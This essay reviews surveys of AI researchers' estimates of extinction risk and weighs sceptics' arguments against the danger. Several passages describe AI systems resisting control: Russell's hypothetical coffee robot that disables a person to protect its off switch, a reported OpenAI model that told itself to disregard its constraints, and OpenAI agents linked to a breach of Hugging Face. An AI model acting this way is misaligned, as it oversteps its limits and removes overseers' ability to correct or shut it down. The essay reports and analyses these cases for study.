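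Researchers who find the whole topic silly could still have guessed it from the names on the invitation and stayed away. Grace tested this in 2022 by sending invitations under different combinations of affiliations and logos, including Oxford University and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The combinations of logos all got response rates of about 8% to 9% before reminders. Rates varied more between affiliations. They were especially high for Oxford alone and especially low for Oxford together with its Future of Humanity Institute, which she puts down to chance. She stresses that this was not a careful experiment. People could also leave after seeing the questions, but the third page was the first to mention extinction, and few of those who answered a question dropped out later.

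From a tiny informal poll, Grace estimates that perhaps 10% of those who didn't respond had reasons related to their opinions, and she thinks even this is too high. Of every 100 people invited in 2023, 85 didn't respond, and 10% of those is between 8 and 9 people. Even if all of them would have answered 0%, and the other non-respondents would have answered like the respondents, the true median would still be 5%, because it would be at about the 45th percentile of the answers that AI Impacts received, which was also 5%.

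Nonresponse could lower the 2024 median much more easily. Across the three versions, only 51% of respondents gave 10% or more. If just 3% of the people invited believed the risk was zero and did not respond, the true share giving 10% or more would be below half.

Other gaps in the sample seem to matter less. Women responded at about two thirds of the average rate in 2023 and expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad, but they made up only about a tenth of the people invited. Researchers with undergraduate degrees from Asian universities were also less likely to respond, and they gave higher probabilities of extinction, so including more of them would have raised the result.

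A different kind of selection happens before AI Impacts sends invitations. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that expert surveys may include too many people who are optimistic about the field's potential. Such people may expect powerful AI to arrive sooner. The effect on their estimates of extinction is unclear, because people who doubt that AI will become powerful have little reason to fear it.

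### Do the survey's funders influence the results?

Some critics suspect that AI Impacts wants alarming results because its funders care about existential risk. Grace says that money for this sort of work has been easy to find, so the group has little reason to please any particular funder. She adds that much of the money raised for the survey goes to respondents, and that it would be odd to spend $100,000 on reducing bias and then bias the results to please a funder.

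That deals with the financial motive, but people who worry about AI could write slanted questions without a funder's encouragement. The better defence is that AI Impacts publishes its questions and has kept most of them almost unchanged since 2016. The *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published both the 2016 and 2023 surveys. Slanted wording would affect the level of the answers each year, and critics can check the text for it. The odd result on the control question shows that wording matters here, though AI Impacts itself reports that result and asks the question in several ways to catch such effects.

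### Does 5% mean "almost never"?

Sceptics can point to a 2023 experiment by Ezra Karger and colleagues, in which participants gave probabilities of extinction close to a million times lower when they were shown the lightning example and the "1 in X" format.

Grace replies that such people would naturally type 0 or 1, that nobody seems to have repeated this result, and that the lower answers may not be the better ones. Someone who has just read about lightning may think of extinction as the same sort of freak accident. She also argues that if 5% means almost never, it is hard to say what 10% or 50% means, and plenty of people give those answers. In 2024 about a quarter of respondents gave 25% or more, and it's very unlikely that they all meant one in a million.

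So the objection doesn't explain the whole survey. It is a stronger argument against treating 5% as a precise number, for example by multiplying it by eight billion lives to decide how much to spend on AI safety. If a different prompt can change people's answers this much, they probably didn't have a definite probability in mind before someone asked.

### Can experts forecast this at all?

Nobody has a track record of forecasting human extinction. AI researchers are inconsistent even on easier questions, such as when machines will be able to do all human work. Their forecasts differ by decades depending on whether they are asked about tasks or occupations. Grace agrees that individual respondents must be fairly inaccurate, because they disagree so much that most must be far from the truth. She treats the results as rough estimates.

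She gives two reasons for asking anyway. First, people often used to claim that nobody who works in AI is worried about extinction, which would have been a good reason for the public to feel reassured if it were true. The survey shows that it's false, however poor the forecasts are. Second, governments have to guess about the future when they decide whether to speed up a technology or regulate it, and she would rather they used the guesses of thousands of relatively well-informed people than the unstated guesses of whoever is in charge.

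The AI Impacts survey is stronger evidence that many researchers don't dismiss the risk than that the risk is 10%. Honest answers are enough to show what researchers believe, but the 10% figure is only right if those beliefs are accurate, and there is little evidence that they are. Bridge engineers know how bridges have failed before, whereas AI researchers estimating the chance of extinction must also guess what governments, companies and future machines will do.

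### What happens in other samples

In 2022, Julian Michael and colleagues surveyed researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language. Of those who responded, 36% agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. This figure is sometimes quoted beside the AI Impacts results, but it is the share of researchers who agreed and doesn't show how likely they thought a catastrophe was. A researcher who put the chance at 2% might have agreed that it was plausible, and a catastrophe as bad as nuclear war need not be existential.

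In February 2026, attendees of the upcoming Summit on Existential Security, who were leaders and prominent thinkers in AI safety and existential risk, estimated the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers publicly, the median was 25% and the mean was 34%. People who think the risk is negligible rarely make a career of reducing it, so a high figure was predictable. The attendees may also be right, and may know more because they have spent years on the problem. But the AI Impacts respondents who had thought a great deal about the subject gave only somewhat higher answers than the others, which suggests that more thought alone wouldn't raise most researchers' estimates from 5% to 25%.

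*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of people who attended an event on the subject at Harvard University. They answered a version of AI Impacts' general question, with the word "unimpeded" added, by choosing from ranges. Before the event began, their median answer was between 40% and 60%, higher than in AI Impacts' survey. The change in wording and the progress of AI since 2023 may each explain some of the difference, but most of it probably comes from who chose to attend.

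Forecasters have given lower figures. Participants in an earlier tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute put the chance of extinction from AI this century near 3%, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. They included specialists and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting events). Their individual answers ranged from less than one in a million to 37%, even after excluding the most extreme 5% at each end and seven people who answered exactly zero. The tournament question covered only extinction, not scenarios in which people survive but lose control, which could explain part of the difference from the AI Impacts results.

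Estimates are higher when the bar for catastrophe is lower. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a panel of 272 experts from research, policy and industry, who rated 24 risks over three rounds in late 2025. They gave 18 of these risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. But a loss of more than $100 billion counted as catastrophic, so a severe cyberattack could qualify without killing anyone. These estimates therefore don't show how likely the experts think extinction is.

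The AI Impacts data were more than 18 months old on publication, and AI had changed a lot since December 2024. In a newer poll, the news site Cybernews questioned 103 researchers online from 1 to 9 October 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 30.4% found it very plausible, and another 33.3% somewhat plausible, that an AI system able to improve itself would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, while 7.8% found it not at all plausible. Yet 48.5% expected AI to have a good effect on humanity in the long run, and 9.7% expected an extremely negative one. We can't infer much about the field from such a small poll, and a "major risk" could range from mass unemployment to extinction.

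Researchers at the companies that build the most advanced systems are probably underrepresented in the AI Impacts sample too. Portfolio notes that these companies publish less and less at the venues AI Impacts uses to find researchers to invite.

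## What do AI researchers worry about most when asked in their own words?

In the summer of 2024, a team at University College London asked AI researchers "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and let them answer in their own words. Only 3.4% of the answers mentioned existential risk. Yet in AI Impacts' survey that December, the median researcher put the chance of extinction or something similarly bad at 10%.

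The UCL team published its first results in *Visions, values, voices* (UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, 2025). *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) describes the open-ended question in more detail. The team collected 43,325 papers on AI posted to an online preprint archive since January 2020 and emailed a random 99,516 of their 165,226 authors. It analysed responses from 4,260 people, who reported working in 92 countries. About 77% worked in universities or research organizations. The sample included scientists who apply AI tools in other fields and social scientists who study AI, as well as AI builders, so it is a less direct guide to builders' views than AI Impacts' list of authors.

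Of these people, 3,718 wrote an answer to the open-ended question. The team sorted the answers by hand after trying software that finds topics in text, which didn't help. One researcher read a tenth of the answers and came up with 65 categories, or codes. After discussion, the team settled on 51 and gave each answer up to three. Someone who feared that AI would destroy jobs and enrich a few companies could therefore count under both jobs and inequality. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam recalls spending the summer reading thousands of answers as the main coder and acknowledges that subjective judgement shaped the categories.

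The table gives the four most common codes, privacy, and the four codes closest to existential risk.

| Code | What it covers | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | people using AI to do harm on purpose | 10.6% |
| Misuse | incorrect or inappropriate use | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | AI spreading false or misleading content | 8.8% |
| Impact on jobs | AI replacing human labour | 7.1% |
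| Privacy | AI exposing or exploiting private information | 4.0% |
| Alignment and control | whether AI fits human values and stays under control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | advanced AI causing catastrophic or irreversible harm | 3.4% |
| Advanced AI | superintelligent or sentient systems | 2.0% |
| Disempowerment | people losing agency or meaning to automation | 1.0% |

No single worry dominated. Some respondents were more troubled by how people talk about AI than by AI itself, with 5.4% worried that the public misunderstands it and 5.1% worried about hype. Another 1.0% worried that progress might stall, and 1.4% said that nothing worried them.

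### How many answers were about losing control?

Existential risk came sixteenth, but the ranks depend on small differences. Privacy, which made the top ten, led existential risk by 0.6 percentage points, or about 22 answers.

The result also depends on which codes are combined. A respondent who feared "eventual disempowerment of humans" was counted under disempowerment, although AI Impacts treats permanent and severe disempowerment as equivalent to extinction in its question. The last four codes in the table add up to 10.4%, about the same as malicious use. Because one answer can have several codes, the true share could be as low as 4.0%, the size of the largest of the four, if the codes overlapped as much as possible. Between 4% and 10% of respondents therefore brought up existential risk or something close to it.

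Grouping the codes can also make the other worries look more common. O'Donovan and colleagues combine malicious use, misuse, overuse and uncritical use, and find at least one of them in nearly 25% of answers. Karanam notes that few people who worried about misuse described a specific case, so a respondent who wrote about AI in the wrong hands might have meant forged essays or an engineered pandemic. The team also put "AGI is approaching but we are not ready in terms of safety" under a separate code for unspecified safety fears, which accounts for another 1.6% of answers. A different coder might well have put that answer under existential risk, and the team doesn't report checking whether a second coder would agree with the first.

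According to Karanam, about the same share of researchers in industry as in academia worried most about existential risk. This is weak evidence, because only 23% of the sample worked outside universities and research organizations, and that group includes government employees. If 3.4% of them gave this answer, that is about 30 people, too few to detect anything but a large difference. The team did find that researchers in firms were more likely than others to say the public worries too much about the risks of AI.

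Expectations about the technology mattered more. Of the respondents, 51% agreed that artificial general intelligence is inevitable and 24% disagreed. Those who thought it inevitable were more likely to name existential risk or alignment (5% vs. 1%) and less likely to name hype (2% vs. 10%). The survey can't show which belief came first, but it makes sense that people who don't expect artificial general intelligence seldom fear it.

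### AI Impacts' objections

In October 2025, AI Impacts compared the UCL survey unfavourably with its own. It pointed to the UCL survey's response rate of 4%, against 15% for its own 2023 survey. It also complained that the UCL researchers had chosen the survey population themselves in a way that was not transparent, had reported no effort to reduce or measure non-response bias, and had apparently excluded 20% of the completed surveys.

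The two teams count responses differently. O'Donovan and colleagues report a rate of 7.6%, based on the 7,595 people who started the survey. Of those invited, 5.3% (5,318 people) finished it, and the team analysed the answers of 4.3% (4,260 people). AI Impacts' 15% includes everyone who answered any question, and 14% reached the last one. By any of these counts, AI Impacts' response rate that year was roughly double UCL's or more, probably in part because it paid participants $50 and UCL paid nothing.

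The excluded surveys look less suspicious now that the team has explained that it kept completed surveys only from people who had clicked "yes" on the consent form. A university generally can't use answers from people who didn't agree to take part. The exclusions would distort the results only if people who skip consent forms have unusual opinions about AI. The 2026 paper also partly addresses the complaint about transparency. It names the archive's four subject categories, gives the dates of the papers, and explains that the team invited a random selection of the authors on its list.

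AI Impacts' point about non-response bias still holds. The UCL team sent two reminders but doesn't report comparing respondents with the people who ignored its emails. It concedes that people interested in such questions are unlikely to be perfectly representative. We don't know whether this raises or lowers the 3.4%. Researchers who fear extinction may have been more eager to answer, or less patient with a survey about public attitudes and responsibility.

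O'Donovan and colleagues call AI Impacts' post interesting but don't reply to these objections one by one. Instead, they criticize AI Impacts for treating researchers as experts who can predict the future, asking them for a probability of extinction, and leaving no room for other ways of thinking about risk. They say this approach reveals very little about researchers' diversity and uncertainty.

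This criticism is only partly fair. A respondent who thinks a probability of extinction is meaningless can't express that view as a percentage. But AI Impacts also asks how much concern misinformation, manipulation and other scenarios deserve, and its respondents' probabilities vary enormously, which is evidence of disagreement. The two teams are also closer on forecasting than the criticism suggests. Karanam values researchers' answers as evidence of how risk is perceived, not as predictions, and AI Impacts warns that its respondents' forecasts are probably unreliable.

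### Can both results be true?

The UCL survey also shows that the share of researchers who name a harm as their biggest worry is a poor guide to how many worry about it at all. Besides answering the open-ended question, respondents could tick any number of harms on a list. Tech Brew (2025) reports that 77% ticked misinformation and 65% ticked the use of personal data without consent. In the open-ended question, only 8.8% named misinformation and 4.0% named privacy. The 4.0% therefore doesn't mean that the other 96% don't care about privacy, and the 3.4% who named extinction may likewise not be the only ones who worry about it.

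To see how the two surveys fit together, imagine 1,000 researchers who take both. Suppose 490 of them put the chance of extinction or a similar disaster at 1%, 250 put it at 10%, and 260 put it at 25%. The median is 10%, and the spread roughly matches the answers AI Impacts got in 2024. Suppose also that 34 of the 1,000 write "extinction" when asked to name the one thing that worries them most.

The UCL and AI Impacts results are compatible. One of the 250 who said 10% might think that machines capable of ending humanity are perhaps forty years away and will probably turn out fine, and she might have seen three forged videos of politicians last week. She could answer 10% when AI Impacts asks her for a probability and "fake videos" when UCL asks what most worries her. If all 1,000 answered as she does, the median would be 10% and nobody would name extinction. But the UCL result isn't evidence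 for the AI Impacts median, because the 966 who wrote something else could also have put the chance at zero.

The 260 who said 25% are harder to explain. Even if all 34 people who wrote "extinction" were in this group, the other 226 saw a 25% chance of losing everything and still worried more about something else. Under the broadest grouping of UCL's codes, at most 104 people named a related worry, so at least 156 of the 260 did not.

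This may be partly because the UCL question invites people to name a cause, while the AI Impacts question specifies an outcome. A researcher who thinks a terrorist will use AI to design a plague might answer 25% in the AI Impacts survey and write "bad actors" in the UCL one, which the UCL team would code as malicious use. One who expects a few companies to rule everyone permanently might write "power concentration". The samples also differ, and AI Impacts may have attracted more worried people.

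Another possibility is that many respondents don't take their own probabilities very seriously. A 25% chance of extinction, multiplied by eight billion people, is two billion expected deaths, and it is hard to see how fake videos could do comparable harm. Most people don't decide what to worry about by multiplication. But if a researcher gives such a high figure and then names a different worry, she may have produced the figure just for the questionnaire, without it affecting how she thinks or works. Asking the same people both questions, and then asking them to explain their answers, would help to settle this.

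O'Donovan and colleagues conclude from their results that policymakers and researchers should work on risks that are already of clear concern "rather than speculating on future potential risks". That may be right, but the 3.4% figure doesn't show it. By the same reasoning, governments could ignore fraud, which only 0.9% named. The result does show that extinction is not what most AI researchers think of first, and that it is wrong to describe the field as preoccupied with it.

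### A panel that rated 24 risks

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the 2026 study mentioned earlier, asked 272 experts how severe and how likely different risks were. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds.

For each risk in their area of expertise, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm by 2030, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5). Harm counted as catastrophic if it involved more than a million deaths, a loss of $100 billion, or comparable damage to things like democracy or privacy. The researchers could then calculate each risk's average severity and its chance of being catastrophic. They asked about a world that carries on as usual and one that makes cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

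"AI misalignment" was the closest of the 24 risks to loss of control, which was not on the list. It covers AI systems that act against human goals and may seek power. "Dangerous capabilities" covers systems able to deceive people, design weapons or copy themselves, whether the harm comes from the system or from people misusing it. A third category, "loss of human agency", includes people handing key decisions to machines. The table compares misalignment with the five most severe risks in a scenario where the world carries on as usual.

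| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% |
| AI misalignment | outside the top five | about 17% |

The figure for misalignment is the sum of the 9% that remained after mitigations and the 8 points that the mitigations removed. False information made the top five for average severity and misalignment did not, even though the experts thought misalignment was more likely to be catastrophic. This can happen because the average also counts moderate harms. A risk that is certain to cause substantial harm, the middle level, scores 3 even though it is never catastrophic, while a risk with an 80% chance of being negligible and a 20% chance of being catastrophic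 scores only 1.8. Experts also disagreed a good deal about misalignment. In their comments, some called it implausible with current systems, and others expected it to be disastrous if it happened.

All the experts, whatever their specialty, also chose the three risks that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, followed by power centralization with 23.5%. Dangerous capabilities got 21.6%, and misalignment was not among the five most popular choices. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth on this list but twentieth by severity. Even after three rounds of estimating harm, the experts didn't simply worry most about the risks they had rated most harmful, which makes the gap between the UCL and AI Impacts results less surprising.

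But *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* is a poor guide to what AI builders think. Almost all its experts had worked on AI risk for at least two years, some had put themselves forward, and only nine said they worked at a company developing the most advanced AI. Its percentages are also much higher than those from forecasting tournaments, which put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at between 0.01% and 0.35%, but the tournaments used a far higher threshold for catastrophe, at least about 800 million deaths.

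## Which reasons have builders given for not worrying?

A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 1% on a questionnaire doesn't have to explain why, so the reasons have to come from articles, public arguments and one large set of interviews. Russell's *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019) collects and answers objections he had read in articles or heard at conferences.

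Russell thought some of the arguments on his list were hardly worth refuting. Two examples are that calculators are superhuman at arithmetic and haven't taken over the world, and that no machine has ever killed millions of people, so none will. He disagrees with everyone on the list, and critics' lists tend to include weak arguments. The seven arguments below are stronger, and well-known researchers have defended most of them.

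### Human-level AI is too far off

Andrew Ng taught AI at Stanford and built it at Google before he became chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu. In March 2016 he told a conference that "worrying about killer robots today is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars" (Higginbotham, 2016, *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*). In a longer version, quoted in *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns*, he said that in hundreds of years people may be dying of pollution on a crowded Mars, but "it's just not productive to work on that right now". He repeated the comparison to Stanford Graduate School of Business (2017), saying that sentient AI might take hundreds or thousands of years.

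The argument is that human-level AI is very far off and nobody can do useful work now on such a distant problem, so researchers should spend their time on something else.

Russell replies that when to start depends on how long the solution takes as well as on when the problem arrives. If astronomers found a large asteroid due to hit Earth in 2069, nobody would suggest waiting until 2068 to start work. Likewise, if human-level machines arrive in 2060 and alignment takes 40 years to solve, researchers should have started in 2020. Russell also objects to the comparison with Mars, because nobody is trying to move billions of people there, while companies and governments are putting huge resources into more capable AI. He thinks AI development is more like planning to move humanity to Mars without considering what people will breathe.

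Russell's asteroid comparison makes his case look a little easier than it is. Astronomers would know the asteroid's size and path, so engineers could start designing a defence at once. In 2016 nobody knew what a human-level machine would look like, and this is the stronger part of Ng's argument.

His first premise has become less plausible. In AI Impacts' 2022 survey, the median date by which respondents gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance was 2060. That date was 2047 in Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey and 2042 in AI Impacts' December 2024 survey. The expected wait fell from 38 years to 18 in about two and a half years. The 2023 respondents also gave a 10% chance by 2027, and anyone deciding when to start has to consider the early dates as well as the median.

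These forecasts are shaky. When AI Impacts asked the same 2023 sample when machines could take over every occupation, the date for a 50% chance was 2116, 69 years later than the sample's other forecast. Ng's argument requires confidence that human-level AI is far away, and forecasts this far apart don't justify that confidence, even if his defenders could cite the later one.

### Present methods will not lead there

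Someone who accepts the date of 2042 may still think human-level AI will come from methods nobody has invented yet. Ng wrote in an undated answer from his Baidu years (*Chief Scientist at Baidu, Andrew Ng, Explains*) that almost all the economic value of deep learning came from supervised learning, in which a system learns from examples that people have labelled. The supply of labelled data therefore limits what the system can do. He saw no "realistic path to AI threatening humanity".

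Yann LeCun took a similar position in a 2019 Facebook argument with Russell, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and others, preserved in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. He wrote that until somebody had "a hint of a beginning of a design" for an autonomous and intelligent machine, they were "arguing about the sex of angels". He has since made a similar case about large language models, the systems behind chatbots, which he doesn't expect to reach human-level intelligence.

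Some builders have argued that it is too early to work on controlling human-level AI. They say that today's methods will fall short of it, that nobody knows which methods will succeed, and that nobody can make a machine safe without knowing how it works.

But new methods can arrive quickly. Dafoe and Russell wrote in 2016 that it is better to anticipate human ingenuity than to underestimate it. Many researchers who think present methods will fail, including LeCun, are trying to invent better ones. If they succeed, their reason for not worrying will no longer hold.

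A few people have gone further and called superhuman AI impossible or meaningless. A 2016 report from Eric Horvitz's hundred-year study said that superhuman robots were probably not "even possible". Russell found no evidence for this in the report, and compared the claim to cancer biologists claiming they had always known there would never be a cure. Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, argued that "smarter than humans" means nothing because intelligence has many dimensions. Russell answered that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memories than people, but people still control whether chimpanzees survive.

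Ng's version is much weaker now, because language models learn mostly from ordinary text that nobody has labelled. Ng had called learning from unlabelled data an exciting possibility, and said that nobody could predict when a breakthrough would come. It came within a few years and removed the limit he had pointed to.

LeCun may still be right that language models will hit some other limit. Neither good test results nor a missing ability can show whether a method will reach human-level AI. Human level may also be the wrong threshold for danger. According to Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), the AI researcher Luc Steels and the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry argue that AI systems able to evolve might become dangerous long before they matched people.

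### Intelligence brings no wish to dominate

The cognitive scientist Steven Pinker, who doesn't build AI, complained in 2015 that stories of AI disaster project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. He suggested that AI might just as well develop "along female lines", able to solve problems but with no desire to dominate (quoted in Shermer, 2017, *Artificial Intelligence Is Not a Threat—Yet*).

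LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador gave this argument a biological basis in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019). Animals that seek dominance do so because natural selection favoured it in their ancestors, not because they are intelligent. Orangutans are among the cleverest animals, yet they live mostly alone and the females don't seek dominance. AI systems didn't evolve by natural selection, so they will have no urge to dominate unless somebody builds one in.

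Russell accepts that nobody will build in such an urge, but denies that this makes the machines safe. In the Facebook argument he described a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. He set this up as a Markov decision process, a simple mathematical model of an agent that chooses actions to collect reward. Suppose coffee is worth 1 point and there is a 1% chance that a person will switch the robot off on the way. If the robot ignores her, its expected reward is 0.99 points. If it can press a button that switches her off first, its expected reward from doing so is 1 point. Pressing the button is the best policy however small the chance that she interferes, even though the robot feels no hatred and has no survival instinct.

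Zador questioned whether this is the best policy. He argued that attacking people is risky because they retaliate. If there is a 5% chance that other people stop the robot after it presses the button, pressing is worth only 0.95 points, so the robot should leave her alone. If the robot were too powerful for anyone to stop, it could protect its off switch with a force field without hurting anybody. Russell replied that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the things he wants to avoid.

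Russell's example proves that a machine can have a reason to disable people without any wish for power, but not that most machines would have such a reason, which depends on the numbers. In *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence*, TurnTrout complains that neither side saw that they should have debated how probable it is that seeking power is the best policy. Zador's defence also gets weaker as machines become more capable, because retaliation threatens them less.

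LeCun and Zador write that intelligence supplies the means to a goal, not the goal itself. Russell, on the other side of the debate, agrees and cites Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis", the idea that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal. LeCun concludes that people can give machines safe goals, while Russell concludes that intelligence won't correct a bad one. The roboticist Rodney Brooks objected that a program clever enough to subvert human society would have to understand the problems it was causing. Russell answers that it could fully understand them and still have no reason to care.

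*The Selfish Machine* challenges LeCun's premise about natural selection. Developers copy and build on the systems that do well and drop the others, which is at least a form of selection, though it doesn't necessarily favour a drive to dominate.

OpenAI had found new cases of misalignment in its own models, according to a CNN article carried by Scripps News in September 2026. One unreleased model had instructed itself to "disregard its normal constraints" on its work. This shows that a system that never evolved can still work against the limits its developers set, though it isn't evidence of a wish to rule anyone.

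### People will keep control

In Russell's experience, perhaps the most common response among AI researchers is that "we can always just switch it off". LeCun offered a fuller version in 2019, with five safeguards:

- Once the robot has delivered the coffee, it has no further reason to protect itself, and people can turn it off.
- Designers would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a very powerful machine an open-ended goal without safeguards.
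- They would have to be rather incompetent not to include a way of adding safeguards later.
- Even a superintelligent machine is a physical object that people can attack.
- People could build a second machine solely to neutralize the first, and it would win if it had similar computing power, because specialized machines beat general ones.

He compared Russell's fear to saying that cars without brakes will kill people. He agreed that they would, but said nobody would be stupid enough to leave out the brakes.

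Others point to the slow pace of development. Michael Shermer, the publisher of *Skeptic* magazine and not a builder, argued in *Apocalypse AI* (2017) that AI has advanced in small steps, which leaves plenty of time to add fail-safe systems. This reasoning depends on three premises: faults will appear while systems are still weak, developers will want to fix them, and they will be able to. If all three hold, no faulty system will become strong enough to escape control.

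Russell disputes the third premise, arguing that a superintelligent system would have thought of the off switch and taken steps to protect it. He writes that people can no more "just" switch it off than they can beat AlphaGo, the champion Go program, by just putting stones on the right squares. Winning moves may exist, but people would have to find them against a better player.

In the exchange over the second premise, LeCun offered Facebook as an example of how objectives can change. The company had stopped maximizing clicks several years earlier and had later stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion. Russell replied that the example supported his own argument, because Facebook had given the wrong objective to a system that reached billions of people, which LeCun had said only stupid people would do. But the example also supports LeCun, because the company noticed the problem and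 changed the objective. People can tolerate a faulty objective if they can correct it before it does too much damage, and Facebook's software was not clever enough to resist correction.

Bengio thought that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem, while Russell was not. He added that a single stupid or greedy person could release a dangerous system even if everyone else took precautions. He also doubted that a guard machine would be reliable. Researchers already train some systems by having one network judge another, and the judges tend to be biased.

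A more basic problem with the comparison to brakes is that cars have brakes because engineers worked on them. Pinker has similarly argued that the "culture of safety in advanced societies" will deal with any serious risks from AI, and Russell replies that a culture of safety consists of people who point out how things could fail. Even if LeCun's argument is a good reason to expect safety research to succeed, it gives little reason to think the research is unnecessary.

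The recent record is mixed. Faults have appeared before any catastrophe, as the gradualists predicted, and developers have been able to study them. But an off switch is of little use if people don't yet know they should press it, and OpenAI traced a breach of the AI start-up Hugging Face to its own agents only after the attack was over. In September 2026 senators from both parties were questioning OpenAI about the breach.

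### Nobody has specified a credible path to killing everyone

In June 2023, a week after the statement on extinction risk appeared, Ng wrote in *Existential Risk?* (2023) that he respected signatories such as Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton but did not understand how AI could lead to human extinction. He said he would keep an open mind and ask some of the people who disagreed with him.

In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues considered how AI might cause human extinction and found no path they thought likely. They wrote that one species wipes out another by competing for resources, by hunting, or by changing the environment. In their view, AI doesn't compete with people for resources, because people supply its electricity and chips, and a superintelligence would presumably see that it needed people alive. It would stop needing them only after machines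 had taken over mining, shipping, power stations and chip factories. That would take a long time, and people could intervene at every major step.

In September 2026, after an employee of the AI company Anthropic resigned over the danger of its work, CNN asked how software would kill 8.3 billion people. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, said that scientific claims must be falsifiable: "You need to be able to prove or disprove them." Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University with a doctorate in microbiology, compared building a virus to assembling Lego without instructions. He said the temperature, order and surroundings all have to be right, and one misplaced piece ruins the whole. He added that designs for chemical weapons are freely available online, but laws and supply controls stop most people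 from making them.

Some builders argue that nobody should accept a prediction of extinction, or at least that nobody should base laws on one, without a step-by-step argument that others can check. They say nobody has yet supplied such an argument for AI.

Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project replied that researchers already ask AI systems which experiments to run, so a much cleverer system might trick somebody into making and releasing a virus. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, suggested automated biological laboratories or self-reproducing robots. But he thinks the details don't matter, because a system that could improve itself would find methods that people can't imagine.

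This is reasonable up to a point. A weak Go player can be sure of losing to AlphaGo without being able to predict a single move. But everyone agrees on which moves are possible in Go, whereas people disagree about whether a machine could make a winning move against humanity in the physical world. Xing argues, in discussing viruses, that cleverness doesn't remove the need for experiments, which often fail. Soares imagines an even cleverer machine, but that doesn't really answer Xing's objection.

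Some of the sceptics' examples are less reassuring than they sound. Khlaaf pointed out that nuclear facilities have no connection to the public internet, and that the Stuxnet worm got into Iran's facilities on a USB drive. Yet the worm damaged those facilities even though they were offline. Controls on chemical supplies stop people who have no licence, but Larsen was imagining a system that worked through people who already had a laboratory.

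The argument also covers only extinction, but permanent loss of human control is an existential catastrophe too. A system that depended on people to run its power stations would have a reason to keep them alive, but not to leave them in charge. Demanding a tested chain of events is fair for a confident prediction but too strict for a 5% chance, since governments prepare for many wars and epidemics whose course nobody can describe in advance.

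The physical part of the case has barely weakened. Elon Musk has repeatedly missed his target dates for bringing humanoid robots to market, according to the CNN article, and Richards and colleagues had predicted that robotics would lag behind software.

### Harms already happening deserve the attention

While at Baidu, Ng wrote that fear of evil AI was leading policymakers to spend resources on "a phantom", when job losses were the more serious problem. His 2023 letter cites the linguist Emily Bender, who lists discrimination, surveillance, data theft and the exploitation of workers among AI's real harms. Richards and colleagues give the fullest version of the argument. They argue that governments can pass only so many laws a year and researchers have limited time, and that present harms are well documented while extinction by AI is very unlikely. They conclude that preventing extinction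 should not be a global priority, although some research on it is worthwhile.

They compare the opposite view to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because hell, however unlikely, would be infinitely bad. On that view, if extinction is infinitely bad, any probability above zero makes preventing it more important than everything else. They point out that people don't set priorities this way. A large asteroid could kill everyone, yet governments spend relatively little on stopping one.

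This is a good objection to anyone who justifies worrying by multiplying a tiny chance by an infinite loss, but few people need to do that. The median AI researcher puts the chance of extinction or a similar disaster at 5% to 10%, which is much higher than the chance of a deadly asteroid strike this century. The conclusion Richards and colleagues draw follows if the true figure is tiny, as they believe, but not if the surveyed researchers are roughly right. The comparison with Pascal doesn't show which estimate is right, so this argument depends on the earlier ones about how likely extinction is.

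Richards and colleagues also suspect that most AI researchers don't really believe in the danger, since they keep working and don't want governments to ban advanced AI. But a researcher could believe in the danger and keep working because she expects others to build the technology anyway, or because she hopes to make it safer.

Progress in AI since 2023 affects this argument only indirectly, by making the estimates of extinction look better or worse. Researchers can test the separate claim that talk of extinction takes attention away from present harms. Some research addresses both extinction risk and present harms, and Richards and colleagues give the example of work on detecting manipulation by AI systems.

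### Past technology panics proved wrong

Ng's letter also endorses the investor Marc Andreessen's argument that each new technology sets off a predictable moral panic. People once feared that elevators would cause brain fever and that recorded sound would harm babies. Oren Etzioni compared worries about killer robots to the weavers who threw their shoes into mechanical looms. Shermer put the historical success rate of apocalyptic predictions at zero. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell seems to have made a similar argument in a 2023 public debate against Bengio and Max Tegmark, according to a commenter's recollection in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*.

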